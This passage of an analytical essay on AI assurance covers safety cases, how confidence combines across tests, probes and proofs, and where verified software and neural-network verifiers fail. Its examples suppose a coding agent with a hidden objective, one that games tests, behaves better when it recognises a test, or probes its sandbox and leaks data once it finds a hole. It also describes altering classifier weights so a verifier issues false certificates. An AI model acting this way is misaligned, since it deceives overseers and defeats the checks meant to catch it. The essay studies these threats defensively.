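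Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they left much untested. The new controls had no supporting evidence yet to weigh. The team did not assess the remaining risk or overall confidence, or explain where the case's target of 1 in 10,000 came from. They designed exercises to check a decision-maker's understanding, such as predicting how the case would change if one piece of evidence turned out weaker, but nobody did them. They also did not compare the cost of the controls with the expected benefits, although the decision was now about investment. The trial shows that a team can use the method to find weaknesses and redesign a system in response, but not that the resulting decisions are better. Neither project was an independent test of the method, because Bloomfield helped to create it and took part in both.

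### Motivated reasoning

Feakins and colleagues criticise how AI researchers write safety cases. In one published template, evidence directly supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument to explain why the evidence is sufficient. The DeepMind reviewers found the same fault in the case they examined. Feakins and colleagues add that engineers in older industries maintain a safety case from design until they retire the system. If AI developers leave out such practices, the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation is no reason to expect them to work for AI.

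A more basic worry is that a developer who needs an argument for releasing a product will usually find one. Each of the four answers leaves room for this, since the developer can choose an experiment it expects to pass, narrow a claim until it is trivial, add a leg that contributes little, or declare a risk acceptable. Engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their bad "epistemic effects" and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That fairly describes good practice, but it doesn't show that a company under pressure to release will follow it.

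Other replies concern who looks for doubts and how. The DeepMind reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias towards finding it safe. They recommend that reviewers judge the remaining risk for themselves before reading the developer's assessment. Barrett and colleagues accept that after-the-fact rationalisations can be highly coherent, and suggest asking whether the case leaves out awkward facts or plays down expert dissent. They looked for such problems in the RobotCorp case and found none, but this isn't very reassuring because they wrote the case themselves.

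Bloomfield and Rushby rely mainly on developers searching vigorously for defeaters in their own work. DeepMind's safety case shows the limits of this. DeepMind listed many of the important defeaters but still concluded that the case would hold for the near future, without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable. Listing doubts restrains a developer only if somebody enforces the rule that an unanswered defeater leaves the claim unsupported. Adjudication therefore needs its own precedence rule, under which a credible doubt prevails over the step it challenges until someone answers it, whichever method raised the doubt. It also needs someone other than the developer to decide which doubts are credible. Otherwise the developer will dismiss too many, and a determined critic could block any system.

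Such a judge would be slow. The DeepMind review took about four person-months for a single round, with no reply from the developer. A judge who applied the standard of indefeasibility strictly might also never approve a high-stakes use of a language model, because so little is known about how these models work. Advocates can answer that refusal is the right decision until more is known. But companies are releasing models anyway, based on several incomplete arguments that they hope will make up for one another's weaknesses.

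## How much confidence agreement between methods adds

Incomplete arguments can make up for one another's weaknesses, but only if they don't all have the same weakness. A company has more reason for confidence in its coding agent if the agent has passed its tests and a probe has found nothing than if it has only one of these results. How much more depends on how likely the tests and the probe are to be wrong together.

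To calculate how much agreement between methods adds to confidence, safety engineers treat confidence as an assessor's probability that a claim is true, and doubt as one minus that probability. Both are personal judgements, though measurements can inform them.

### Multiplying doubts

Suppose engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover code that should never run but that a fault might activate. Testing makes them 95% confident of this, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, makes them 90% confident. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, picture all the ways the claim could be false as an area on a page. Each method rules out part of the area, and together they rule out the sum of the two parts minus their overlap. If the methods are independent, static analysis rules out 90% of what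 testing covers, just as it rules out 90% of everything else. The overlap is then $c_1c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two confidences, and the combined confidence $c$ satisfies

$$c = c_1 + c_2 - c_1c_2, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad 1-c = (1-c_1)(1-c_2).$$

In other words, the doubts multiply. Doubts of 5% and 10% leave a doubt of 0.5%, so the engineers can be 99.5% confident.

The claim that the methods are independent also needs support. If the engineers are only 90% confident of it, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%. This seems too low, because testing alone provided 95%. They give the argument no weight if the methods are dependent, but even if static analysis only repeated what testing had found, the engineers would still have the 95% from testing. Including that would give 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. The lower figure makes sense only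 if whatever made the methods dependent would also discredit the tests.

Independence matters much more when the individual arguments are weak. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four arguments behind Anthropic's "very unlikely" claim about unknown misalignment leaves a doubt of 20%. The joint doubt is 0.16% if the arguments are independent, but still 20% if a single mistake would undermine all four.

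Assessors who don't know how two methods depend on each other can at least put limits on the answer:

$$\max(c_1, c_2) \;\le\; c \;\le\; \min(1,\, c_1 + c_2).$$

If two legs of an assurance argument each give 49% confidence, their combined confidence could be anywhere from 49%, if they rule out exactly the same concerns, to 98%, if they rule out entirely different ones. If the legs are independent, it would be 74%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying each of these assumptions and investigating further if the difference matters.

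### When the methods answer different questions

Doubts multiply only when each method supports the same claim. Domain separation tries to avoid this situation by giving each method its own claims, and the price is that agreement adds much less. Suppose that 60% of the concern about a system relates to one hazard, 30% to a second, and 10% to everything else, including both hazards at once. If the assessor's confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%, confidence in the whole is the weighted sum:

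$$0.6 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 80\% = 90.5\%.$$

A weighted sum cannot exceed its highest term. If nobody had examined the last category, the total would be 82.5%, and even perfect evidence about the two hazards couldn't raise it above 90%. So for the coding agent, a flawless proof about data leaks can't compensate for having no evidence about security flaws in the code it writes.

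Other arguments succeed only if every step does. Bloomfield and Rushby revisit an AI safety case which claimed that a dangerous function would go offline within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. For that to happen, monitoring had to detect the attack, staff had to update the safety case, and someone had to take the system down. Confidence in these steps, each assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, was 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying these gives about 22% confidence that all three would succeed.

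The table shows how much the structure matters. In every row, an assessor has three supporting claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the supporting claims relate to the main one | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and their dependence is unknown | One minus the sum of the doubts, as a worst case | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 61.2% |
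| Each builds on the one before | 90% × 89% × 95%, where the last two figures assume that the earlier claims hold | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate part of the concern | Average with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
| All support the same claim and overlap completely | The highest of the three | 90% |
| All support the same claim independently | One minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

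The doubt in the first row is about 150 times the doubt in the last, so careful work on choosing the row is probably more useful to an assessor than further refinement of the three percentages.

### Mistakes that affect both proof and testing

Proof and testing seem likely to be independent, and some regulators have favoured arguments with one leg of each kind. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) analyses a simple version. The proof leg is certain if the specification captures what the engineers need, but there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, so this leg alone gives 90% confidence. The testing leg also has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption, for example about how well the tests represent real use. Even if its assumptions are true, the limited number of tests leaves a 10% doubt, so this leg alone gives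 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

If the two assumptions fail independently, the two legs together give 98.1% confidence. The claim can be false only if the specification is wrong (10%) and the testing leg has also failed (19%), which leaves a doubt of 1.9%. But if the assumptions always fail together, the combined confidence is 90%, the same as from the proof alone.

Bloomfield and Littlewood think it unreasonable simply to assume independence here. Engineers who discovered that their tests misrepresented real use would wonder what else they had misunderstood, including the specification. Having different people check a result doesn't guarantee independence either. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of more than a century of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. It found that physicists were persistently overconfident about their accuracy, even though rivals around the world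 checked their work.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) gives a more detailed model, for the claim that a safety system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. One leg of the argument is a formal verification against a specification. The other is a long run of tests, judged by an oracle, which is whatever decides if each test output is right. Littlewood and Wright connect these in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertain facts bear on which others. An error in the specification makes a bad system more likely, and may also make an error in the oracle more likely, since the same misunderstanding can produce both errors. They assume pessimistically that any system passes verification against a wrong specification, and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

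AI developers can easily create the same problem by using one definition of cheating both to grade an agent's tests and to label the training data for a probe. If the definition omits some kind of cheating, both the tests and the probe will miss it.

In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the proof alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, as do 4,602 failure-free tests alone. Together they leave 0.045, which is substantially lower, but multiplying the two doubts would have given 0.014. Nearly nine-tenths of the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the specification and the oracle are both wrong, in which case neither result is valid evidence.

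Even this example is favourable, because it assumes that the specification and the oracle are both wrong less often than they would be if their errors were independent. It gives the specification a 35% chance of being wrong and the oracle a 50% chance, so both would be wrong 17.5% of the time under independence, but the example uses 10%. Littlewood and Wright give the covariance as positive, but their probabilities make it negative. With independent errors, their formula leaves a doubt of about 0.07. In another of their examples, the specification and the oracle each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and both are wrong 10% of the time instead of the 4% that independence would imply. The proof alone then leaves a doubt of 0.12 and the tests alone leave 0.074. Using both leaves 0.062, so adding the proof to the tests removes only about a sixth of the doubt.

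### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright found that a second favourable result can even reduce confidence in a claim. In their most striking example, an assessor's confidence falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure.

The clean record counts against the system because the assessor expected some failures. In the example, if the specification is right, the system should fail about once in 2,500 demands. That rate satisfies the claim, but it should produce about seven failures in 17,921 tests. Since there were none, either the system is much better than expected or the oracle is missing failures, and the probability that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%. The assessor believes that a wrong oracle usually goes with a wrong specification, and that a system built to a wrong specification is probably very unreliable.

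A proof can have the same effect. In another example, 10,006 failure-free tests raise an assessor's confidence from 80% to 99.96%. Adding a successful verification lowers it to 96.7%, even though the verification alone would have raised it to 96.6%. The assessor thought the system had only about a 1% chance of being perfect, so verification was very unlikely to succeed if the specification was correct. If the specification was wrong, verification was certain to succeed. The proof therefore raises the probability of a wrong specification from about 0.04% to 3.7%, and most of the remaining doubt comes from that possibility.

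Littlewood and Wright found these cases by searching through possible beliefs with a computer, and they leave open whether the effect occurs when real experts judge real systems. Some of the beliefs look unrealistic, such as near-certainty that a specification is correct, and the pessimistic assumptions about wrong specifications and oracles may exaggerate the effect. They couldn't find a case in which adding tests to a supportive proof lowered confidence. They also showed that failure-free tests can never count against a claim that the system is perfect. A perfect system passes every test in their model, so

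$$P(\text{perfect} \mid \text{no failures}) = \frac{P(\text{perfect})}{P(\text{no failures})} \ge P(\text{perfect}).$$

Even if the effect is rare, a similar caution applies in practice. If developers expected a coding agent to game a few tests in every thousand and the grader reports none in 20,000, they should check the grader before trusting the result.

Checking the foundation that the methods share can also help more than adding another method. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example, with invented numbers, in which a faulty system has a 33% chance of passing its tests, largely because the oracle is poor. The chance falls to 13%, with no extra tests, if engineers must first confirm that the specification is easy to test against.

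### A safeguard that may be perfect

Multiplying two small failure probabilities is easier to justify in one case, when either of two safeguards can prevent an accident. Even then, the result is too low if the safeguards tend to fail on the same demands. Experiments have shown that separately written programs do this, because some demands are hard for everyone. If one program fails, the demand is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Two such safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands can therefore be expected to fail together more often than once in a million.

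Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, get around this by asking a different question about the second safeguard. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it is free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and simple enough that it might never fail because of a design fault. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that it has any dangerous design fault at all. Then

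$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A\, p_B.$$

Both systems can fail together only if the complex main system fails and the simple backup is imperfect. At worst, an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does. Whether the backup contains a fault was settled when engineers built it, so a demand drawn at random later doesn't depend on it. The probability that both fail is therefore at most $p_A \times p_B$. If $p_A$ is 1 in 1,000 and $p_B$ is 1%, the bound is 1 in 100,000.

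A coding agent in a verified sandbox can leak data only if it attempts a leak and the sandbox has a flaw. Tests could provide the probability of an attempt, and a proof, with some allowance for wrong assumptions, could provide the probability of a flaw. Multiplying the two assumes that attempts are independent of flaws. They would not be independent if the agent explored its sandbox and tried to leak data only after finding a hole, because it would then rarely make an attempt in a sound sandbox but might often do so in a flawed one. The company would instead need the rate of attempts in a flawed sandbox, which could be close to 1.

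The bound is also an average over sandboxes that might or might not be flawed. Over a million sessions, even if attempts are unrelated to flaws, the company faces a 99% chance of no leaks and a 1% chance of up to 1,000, rather than the ten leaks that a rate of 1 in 100,000 suggests.

Assessors don't know $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, and this uncertainty reintroduces dependence. Littlewood and Rushby point out that an assessor's beliefs about the two will generally be linked, since a problem that was hard for one team was probably hard for the other. Suppose the problem is equally likely to have been easy, with $p_A$ at 0.0002 and $p_B$ at 0.002, or hard, with both nine times higher. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1%, but the average of the products is 1.64 in 100,000, about two-thirds higher than the product of the averages.

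Testing may not help much with $p_B$ either. According to Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, even an endless run of failure-free tests doesn't, in the worst case, raise confidence in perfection, because a system with a tiny failure rate would produce the same record. They propose aiming instead for "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that the system will probably never fail during its lifetime. For a reactor that needs its protection system about 100 times in 50 years, 1 failure in 10,000 demands would be low enough. A coding agent that runs millions of commands would need a far lower rate.

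### Different instruments, same mistake

Philosophers of science commonly hold that agreement between different kinds of evidence is impressive when the methods rely on different materials or theories, as light and electron microscopes do. Stegenga and Menon (2017) argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that this isn't enough.

One of their cases is the mesosome, a structure that biologists in the 1950s and 1960s thought they had discovered inside bacteria. They saw it with both kinds of microscope and after several chemical treatments, and other researchers purified it and spent years trying to work out its function. Most scientists now think that sample preparation created it, so both kinds of microscope were showing the same defect in the samples. A probe and a behavioural test can have a similar problem if researchers run both on the same artificial prompts. If the model recognises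 the prompts as a test, both methods examine it only while it is behaving better than it otherwise would.

Even methods with nothing in common can mislead when their results are combined. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder with many suspects, half of them from the town of La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, while both figures are 40% among the others. Each clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%, even though the laboratory methods for hair and blood are entirely separate.

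Conditional independence guarantees that agreement between two results adds confidence. Two results are conditionally independent if learning one wouldn't change the probability of the other for someone who already knew whether the claim was true or false. Assessors can then multiply the results' likelihood ratios, which are the ratios used in Good and Turing's measure of evidence. Stegenga and Menon add that researchers often can't tell whether results are conditionally independent.

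Likelihood ratios also show how multiplying doubts can overstate confidence. In the earlier example, testing gave 95% confidence in the program and static analysis gave 90%. If the engineers were already 80% confident before doing either, testing raised the odds from 4:1 to 19:1, a factor of 4.75, and static analysis alone would have raised them to 9:1, a factor of 2.25. Together they raise the odds to about 43:1, or 97.7%. Multiplying the doubts gave 99.5% because it counted the engineers' initial confidence twice.

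Varied evidence is still usually better than uniform evidence, but there are exceptions even when the sources are fairly trustworthy. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, by Claveau and Grenier, gives an example that is easily adapted to a probe. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is 50% likely to have a hidden objective. There are two possible signs of a hidden objective, each of which appears in 33% of models that have one and 1% of models that don't. The probe is 75% likely to be reliable. If it is unreliable, it has a 33% chance of always firing and a 67% chance of never firing.

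When the probe fires for the first sign, the probability of a hidden objective rises to 79%. When it also fires for the second sign, the probability falls to 67%. Even a model with a hidden objective would seldom show both signs, so firing for both suggests that the probe fires at everything. Checking the first sign again would have left the probability at 79%.

The remedy is to vary the instrument as well as the question. In the models that Claveau and Grenier studied, replacing one shared source with two fully independent sources always strengthened the support that two positive reports gave a hypothesis, but testing a different consequence of the hypothesis did not always do so. They conclude that seeking variety is a good rule of thumb with exceptions. Even under their least favourable interpretation, slightly more variety helped in roughly three-quarters of the parameter combinations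 they examined, though nobody knows how often real cases fall into the other quarter.

### Working through a conflict

The same reasoning applies when two methods disagree. Suppose a company thinks there is a 2% chance that its coding agent has a hidden objective. An agent with one would pass the company's tests with probability 0.6, and an agent without one would pass with probability 0.99. A probe fires for 95% of agents with a hidden objective and 1% of those without. The agent passes the tests, and the probe fires. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hidden objective is now

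$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.6 \times 0.95}{0.02 \times 0.6 \times 0.95 \;+\; 0.98 \times 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 54\%.$$

If the probe's false-alarm rate is 10% instead of 1%, the answer drops to about 11%.

The tests have little influence in either version because they are poor at distinguishing agents with a hidden objective from those without one. Passing them would by itself reduce the probability of a hidden objective only from 2% to 1.2%. With better tests, which an agent with a hidden objective would pass only 5% of the time, the 54% probability would fall to 9%. Always following the probe would give one verdict across all these cases, and always following the tests would also give one verdict throughout.

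The calculation assumes conditional independence, which means that among agents with a hidden objective, those that pass the tests are just as likely to set off the probe as those that fail, and the same is true among agents without one. If this assumption is wrong, the 54% could still fall only to about 53% with these numbers, because the probe catches nearly every agent with a hidden objective, including those that pass the tests. It could rise almost to 100% if the harmless agents that set off the probe were the same few that fail the tests. With the 10% false-alarm rate, the answer stays between 10% and 12% however the results depend on each other.

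These limits hold only if the error rates are right. The 95% detection rate would probably come from models in which researchers had deliberately planted an objective. If the probe caught only half of the objectives that arose by accident and survived testing, the 54% would fall to 38%. The false-alarm rate is even harder to establish. To be 95% confident that it is below 1%, the company would need to try the probe on 299 independently trained models without a hidden objective and get no alarms. It would probably struggle to find that many comparable models, or to confirm that none had a hidden objective.

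## What happens when a test contradicts a proof

When a probe and a test disagree, an assessor has to weigh their error rates. The assessor has less to weigh when a test contradicts a proof, because even one case of something happening is incompatible with a proof that it never happens.

Let $M$ be the mathematical model that the engineers reasoned about, $S$ the running system, $X$ the set of inputs the theorem covers, and $\varphi$ the specified property. The proof establishes that

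$$\varphi(x, M(x)) \ \text{ holds for every } x \in X,$$

and a tester finds an input $x_0$ in $X$ for which $\varphi(x_0, S(x_0))$ is false. Both results can be right only if $M(x_0)$ differs from $S(x_0)$, so that the model misdescribes the system. If the two outputs are the same, the theorem is false, and either the proof started from a false axiom or the checker accepted a bad proof. The tester may also have found behaviour that nobody wants but that $\varphi$ permits. In that case the theorem is still true, and the specification needs to change.

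### Finding the fault

Suppose the coding agent's verified sandbox leaks the contents of a secret file to an outside server. The engineers could look for the fault in this order, starting with the checks that take the least work.

1. Repeat the failure on a fresh copy of the exact version that the proof covers. If it doesn't recur, the test record may be wrong, somebody may have tested another version, or the fault may be intermittent.
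2. Compare the case with the formal statement, term by term. Perhaps the file had no "Secret" label, or the specification counted that server as internal. Then the theorem never covered this case.
3. Run the mathematical model on the same input. For a sandbox like Tether, this means giving the policy the recorded actions. If the policy denies an upload that really took place, the fault lies between the model and the system. The sandbox may have translated the upload as a harmless "read", for example, or a component beneath it may have failed.
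4. If the model leaks too, the theorem is false. List every axiom the proof uses, then check the proof again with a separately written checker.
5. After the repair, write tests for the assumption that failed, and look for other claims that depend on it.

The third step is easy for Cedar because its Lean model is a program. If a model is too abstract to run, engineers have to test its assumptions about the system one at a time.

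### Where verified software has failed

Research on ordinary software suggests where to look first when a test contradicts a proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Each had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. The study found 16 bugs through testing and code review.

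| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk) | 11 | When the network delivered a packet twice, Chapar applied the old update again and overwrote a newer value. |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's verification framework could pass incorrect programs if it received a signal from the operating system. |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't guarantee that each request takes effect exactly once. |
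| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Most of these bugs came from false assumptions about the surroundings. Verdi's developers, for instance, assumed that a single read from the network would always return a client's whole request, so the server crashed when only part of it arrived.

The proved parts held up well. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for protocol bugs, which their survey of known bugs showed to be common even in mature unverified systems. The faulty interface components typically had only a few hundred lines of code, so they built testing tools that concentrate on the interfaces and leave the verified code alone. These tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The researchers caution that the three systems were research prototypes, and that by focusing on source code they may have missed faults elsewhere, such as in the operating system.

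*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar result. The researchers tested several compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, by giving them random programs and comparing the results. They reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof of most of its translation steps, and it had faults in parts that the proof did not cover. For example, its formal description of one processor did not limit the size of a number within an instruction, so CompCert could produce instructions that the processor could not encode. But after about six years of computing time, the researchers had found no program that the latest version translated wrongly.

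In both studies, the theorems were good evidence about what they covered, and most failures occurred at the limits of that coverage. Engineers who find a counterexample in a system like these should probably suspect the proof's assumptions before the proof itself.

### Rounding errors in neural networks

When a test contradicts a proof about a neural network, the reason is often that the proof assumes exact arithmetic. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that rounding can make a proof of local robustness invalid for the network that actually runs.

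They used MIPVerify, which is supposed to either prove this property for an image or produce a small change that alters the label. They took images that had passed and darkened each one until it only just passed. They then found the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, and made tiny random adjustments to the pixels until rounding changed the label.

Jia and Rinard used 64 images and five ways of running the networks on ordinary processors and graphics chips. In 82 of the 320 combinations, they found an image that contradicted the tool's answer. A fast calculation method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of these, and the most resistant method for 8. The same weights can therefore satisfy a property with one software library and violate it with another, so a proof about a network is incomplete unless it specifies how the network will run.

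Jia and Rinard reject safety margins as a fix because nothing guarantees that a margin is large enough. For example, engineers might verify a network for changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel but claim robustness only up to 0.09999. A more conservative tool, CROWN, passed none of the darkened digit images, but Jia and Rinard also designed a network for which it gave wrong results.

Their darkened images were artificial, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar violations for unaltered test images. The verifier's calculations can also be wrong. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* describes how an attacker can use rounding errors to design a network whose true robustness differs from what the verifier computes.

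A 2026 experiment removed errors in the checker to see whether the network's rounding was enough to cause trouble. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that other researchers had formally verified and that calculates with exact fractions. It passes an image $x$ if, for every competing label,

$$m(x) > L\varepsilon,$$

where $m(x)$ is the lead of the network's chosen label over the competitor, $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted change to the image, and $L$ limits how fast the lead can shrink as the image changes. The true lead usually shrinks more slowly than $L$ allows, which might have left enough slack to absorb the rounding.

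For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, which are smaller than the changes people care about. Murray then altered the first classifier's weights to add a million to each value in the last hidden layer and cancel the addition in the next layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but on a real computer, rounding such large numbers obscures the small differences that determine the label. Accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still passed 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. With similar changes to the other two classifiers, at least 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates were false.

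A company that trains its own classifier may not need to worry much about this, but one that accepts a stranger's classifier because it passed verification should. An accuracy test wouldn't expose the altered weights. Murray's own certifier adds a limit on the rounding error for every nearby image, and it rejected all the certificates that the experiments had refuted. A computer has checked the theory behind it, but the program that applies the theory is unverified Python, so it too needs testing.

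### How a competition settles disagreements

In the verification competition VNN-COMP, one tool often reports a proof where another reports a counterexample, and usually nobody knows the correct answer in advance. Ladner and colleagues describe a rule for settling these conflicts. The tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it. The organisers then run the network on that input themselves, using a fixed version of standard software, and ignore the output that the tool reported.

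A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one costs 150, and a tool that gives up or runs out of time gets nothing. If a tool is right with probability $p$, guessing pays only when

$$10p > 150(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac{15}{16} \approx 94\%.$$

Rounding makes it hard to define a valid counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that fell outside the stated limits by up to a small tolerance. One tool could then prove the original property while another refuted a slightly looser version, and both would count as correct. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the specification exactly, and a counterexample counted against another tool's proof only if the output also broke the property exactly. If the output came within 0.0001 of breaking the property, the tool that found it still got full points, but rival tools were not penalised. The organisers accept that the result in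 some borderline cases will still depend on the software that runs the network.

Claims of proof get much less scrutiny, since a tool loses points for a false one only if somebody refutes it. SobolBox, one of the 13 tools, samples a network's outputs, refines the most extreme ones, and reports a property as proved if the estimated range contains no violation. Some of the competition's reported proofs are therefore behavioural tests, and SobolBox's developer describes the tool's proof claims as high-confidence but unsound. The published results nevertheless list 204 properties as proved by SobolBox and count only two of its answers, of any kind, as incorrect.

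The error counts need similar care, because they include missing or badly recorded counterexamples. The tool Agate had 955 errors and a total score of zero, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no errors, although its developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it in two months. That is a good sign, but Vibecheck may still have made errors that nobody found.

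Problems with known answers test the tools more directly. The 2026 competition included 100 such problems that Edoardo Manino, one of the organisers, built from logic puzzles, half with a solution and half without. Another set of 60 included networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with standard attacks. The organisers say they will explore using known answers to decide which tool is right.

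### Using interpretability to shorten a proof

Most of the competition's problems concern small regions around particular inputs. Proving something about a network's behaviour across all inputs by running it on each one quickly becomes impossible as the number of possible inputs grows. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses an understanding of the network's internals to avoid most of that work.

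The researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers examined the weights and found that a model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whichever number gets the most attention. The order of the numbers in the input has little effect.

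This explanation suggested ways to shorten the proof. One proof splits the network into separate paths and shows that if the model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on others. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation to avoid checking even those sequences individually. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
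|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation, but combine the errors more crudely | About 2 million | 34.9% |

Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes that the unexplained part does as much damage as possible. The calculation $C$ therefore satisfies

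$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M)$$

for every model $M$ of this kind, whether or not the researchers understood it correctly. A mistaken explanation makes the guarantee weaker but not false. This is an attractive way to combine the two methods, because nobody has to trust the interpretation.

Better understanding helped in two ways. Proofs that left less of the model unexplained tended to be shorter, though shorter proofs usually gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for models that fitted the explanation more closely. This relationship was only moderate, with closeness of fit accounting for about 41% of the variation in the guarantees even for the type of proof with the clearest trend.

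One wrong answer doesn't contradict a guarantee about average accuracy. To contradict a guarantee of 95.3%, a tester would have to find about 787,000 sequences that the model gets wrong. A model could meet that guarantee and still have a back door that a few thousand sequences trigger, so the guarantee would be little use for supporting a claim that a behaviour is absent.

The main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger models is that worst-case errors build up. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the weight matrices separately, each simplification introduced only a small error, but they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

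Researchers have since tried to extend the approach. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network for accuracy and simplicity. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) addresses the need to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. A crosscoder is a tool that learns to describe a network's activations at many layers with one shared set of features, and the paper shows how to turn this description into a proof. If the description is off by at most $e_{l-1}$ at one layer, then at the next it is off by at most

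$$e_l \le K_l\, e_{l-1} + t_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that layer $l$ can magnify a difference, and $t_l$ is the new error from describing that layer's calculation. If every layer could triple a difference, an error would have to count for nearly 20,000 times as much nine layers later.

The researchers studied language models that write simple stories, the largest with 124 million parameters. They reduced one source of new error by training crosscoders to rely on a single feature at each neuron. In one layer of a 33-million-parameter model, keeping only the strongest feature then preserved about 60% of the crosscoder's performance, up from 10%. The method can give a meaningful guarantee for one such layer, but its guarantee for a whole model is still too weak to exclude anything.

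Other work uses proof to strengthen interpretability. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) take a finding about one input, such as which words receive the most attention, and certify that it holds for every input within a limited distance of that one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks provable guarantees for the automated discovery of circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. Neither approach can yet prove that a large language model has no hidden objective.

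### When a counterexample should override the proof

This evidence supports fairly well the rule that a checked proof takes precedence while its assumptions hold. The protocols in the three distributed systems and the verified parts of CompCert survived long searches for errors. After a reproducible leak, however, the company should stop relying on the sandbox at once, even if it takes weeks to find out which assumption failed. The proof can take precedence again after engineers repair the fault and test the repair.

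The location of the fault determines how many other claims come into doubt. If the sandbox mistranslated one kind of command, other claims that rely on that translation need checking, but the theorem doesn't need a new proof. If the specification omitted a server, the same omission may affect every system that uses the specification. A bug in the proof checker is the most serious fault because it casts doubt on every theorem the checker has accepted, including theorems about unrelated systems.

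One objection is that this lets any unreliable test overturn a proof. VNN-COMP's rules suggest a reasonable standard for preventing that: the test must supply a specific input, and an independent rerun on that input must violate the exact property that was proved. This standard is harder to meet for AI agents, because their outputs vary and the files and websites they use change. Developers therefore need to record enough of each run for someone else to replay it.

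The burden of proof that suits a competition would still be too strict for a company deciding whether to keep an agent running. If a secret may have leaked, the company can suspend the agent on an unconfirmed report and investigate afterwards, because losing a few hours of work usually does less harm than a second leak. It should withdraw the claim that the sandbox is secure until the investigation is over, but it needn't conclude that the theorem is false.

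A lack of counterexamples does little to support a proof's assumptions unless testers have looked where those assumptions are likely to fail. The altered classifiers in Murray's experiment did almost as well as the originals on ordinary images, and even a targeted search found no counterexamples to most of their certificates. For the coding agent, testers would learn more about the sandbox by trying commands it might mistranslate than by running another thousand programming tasks.

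## What it means when a model's internal states and its behaviour point different ways

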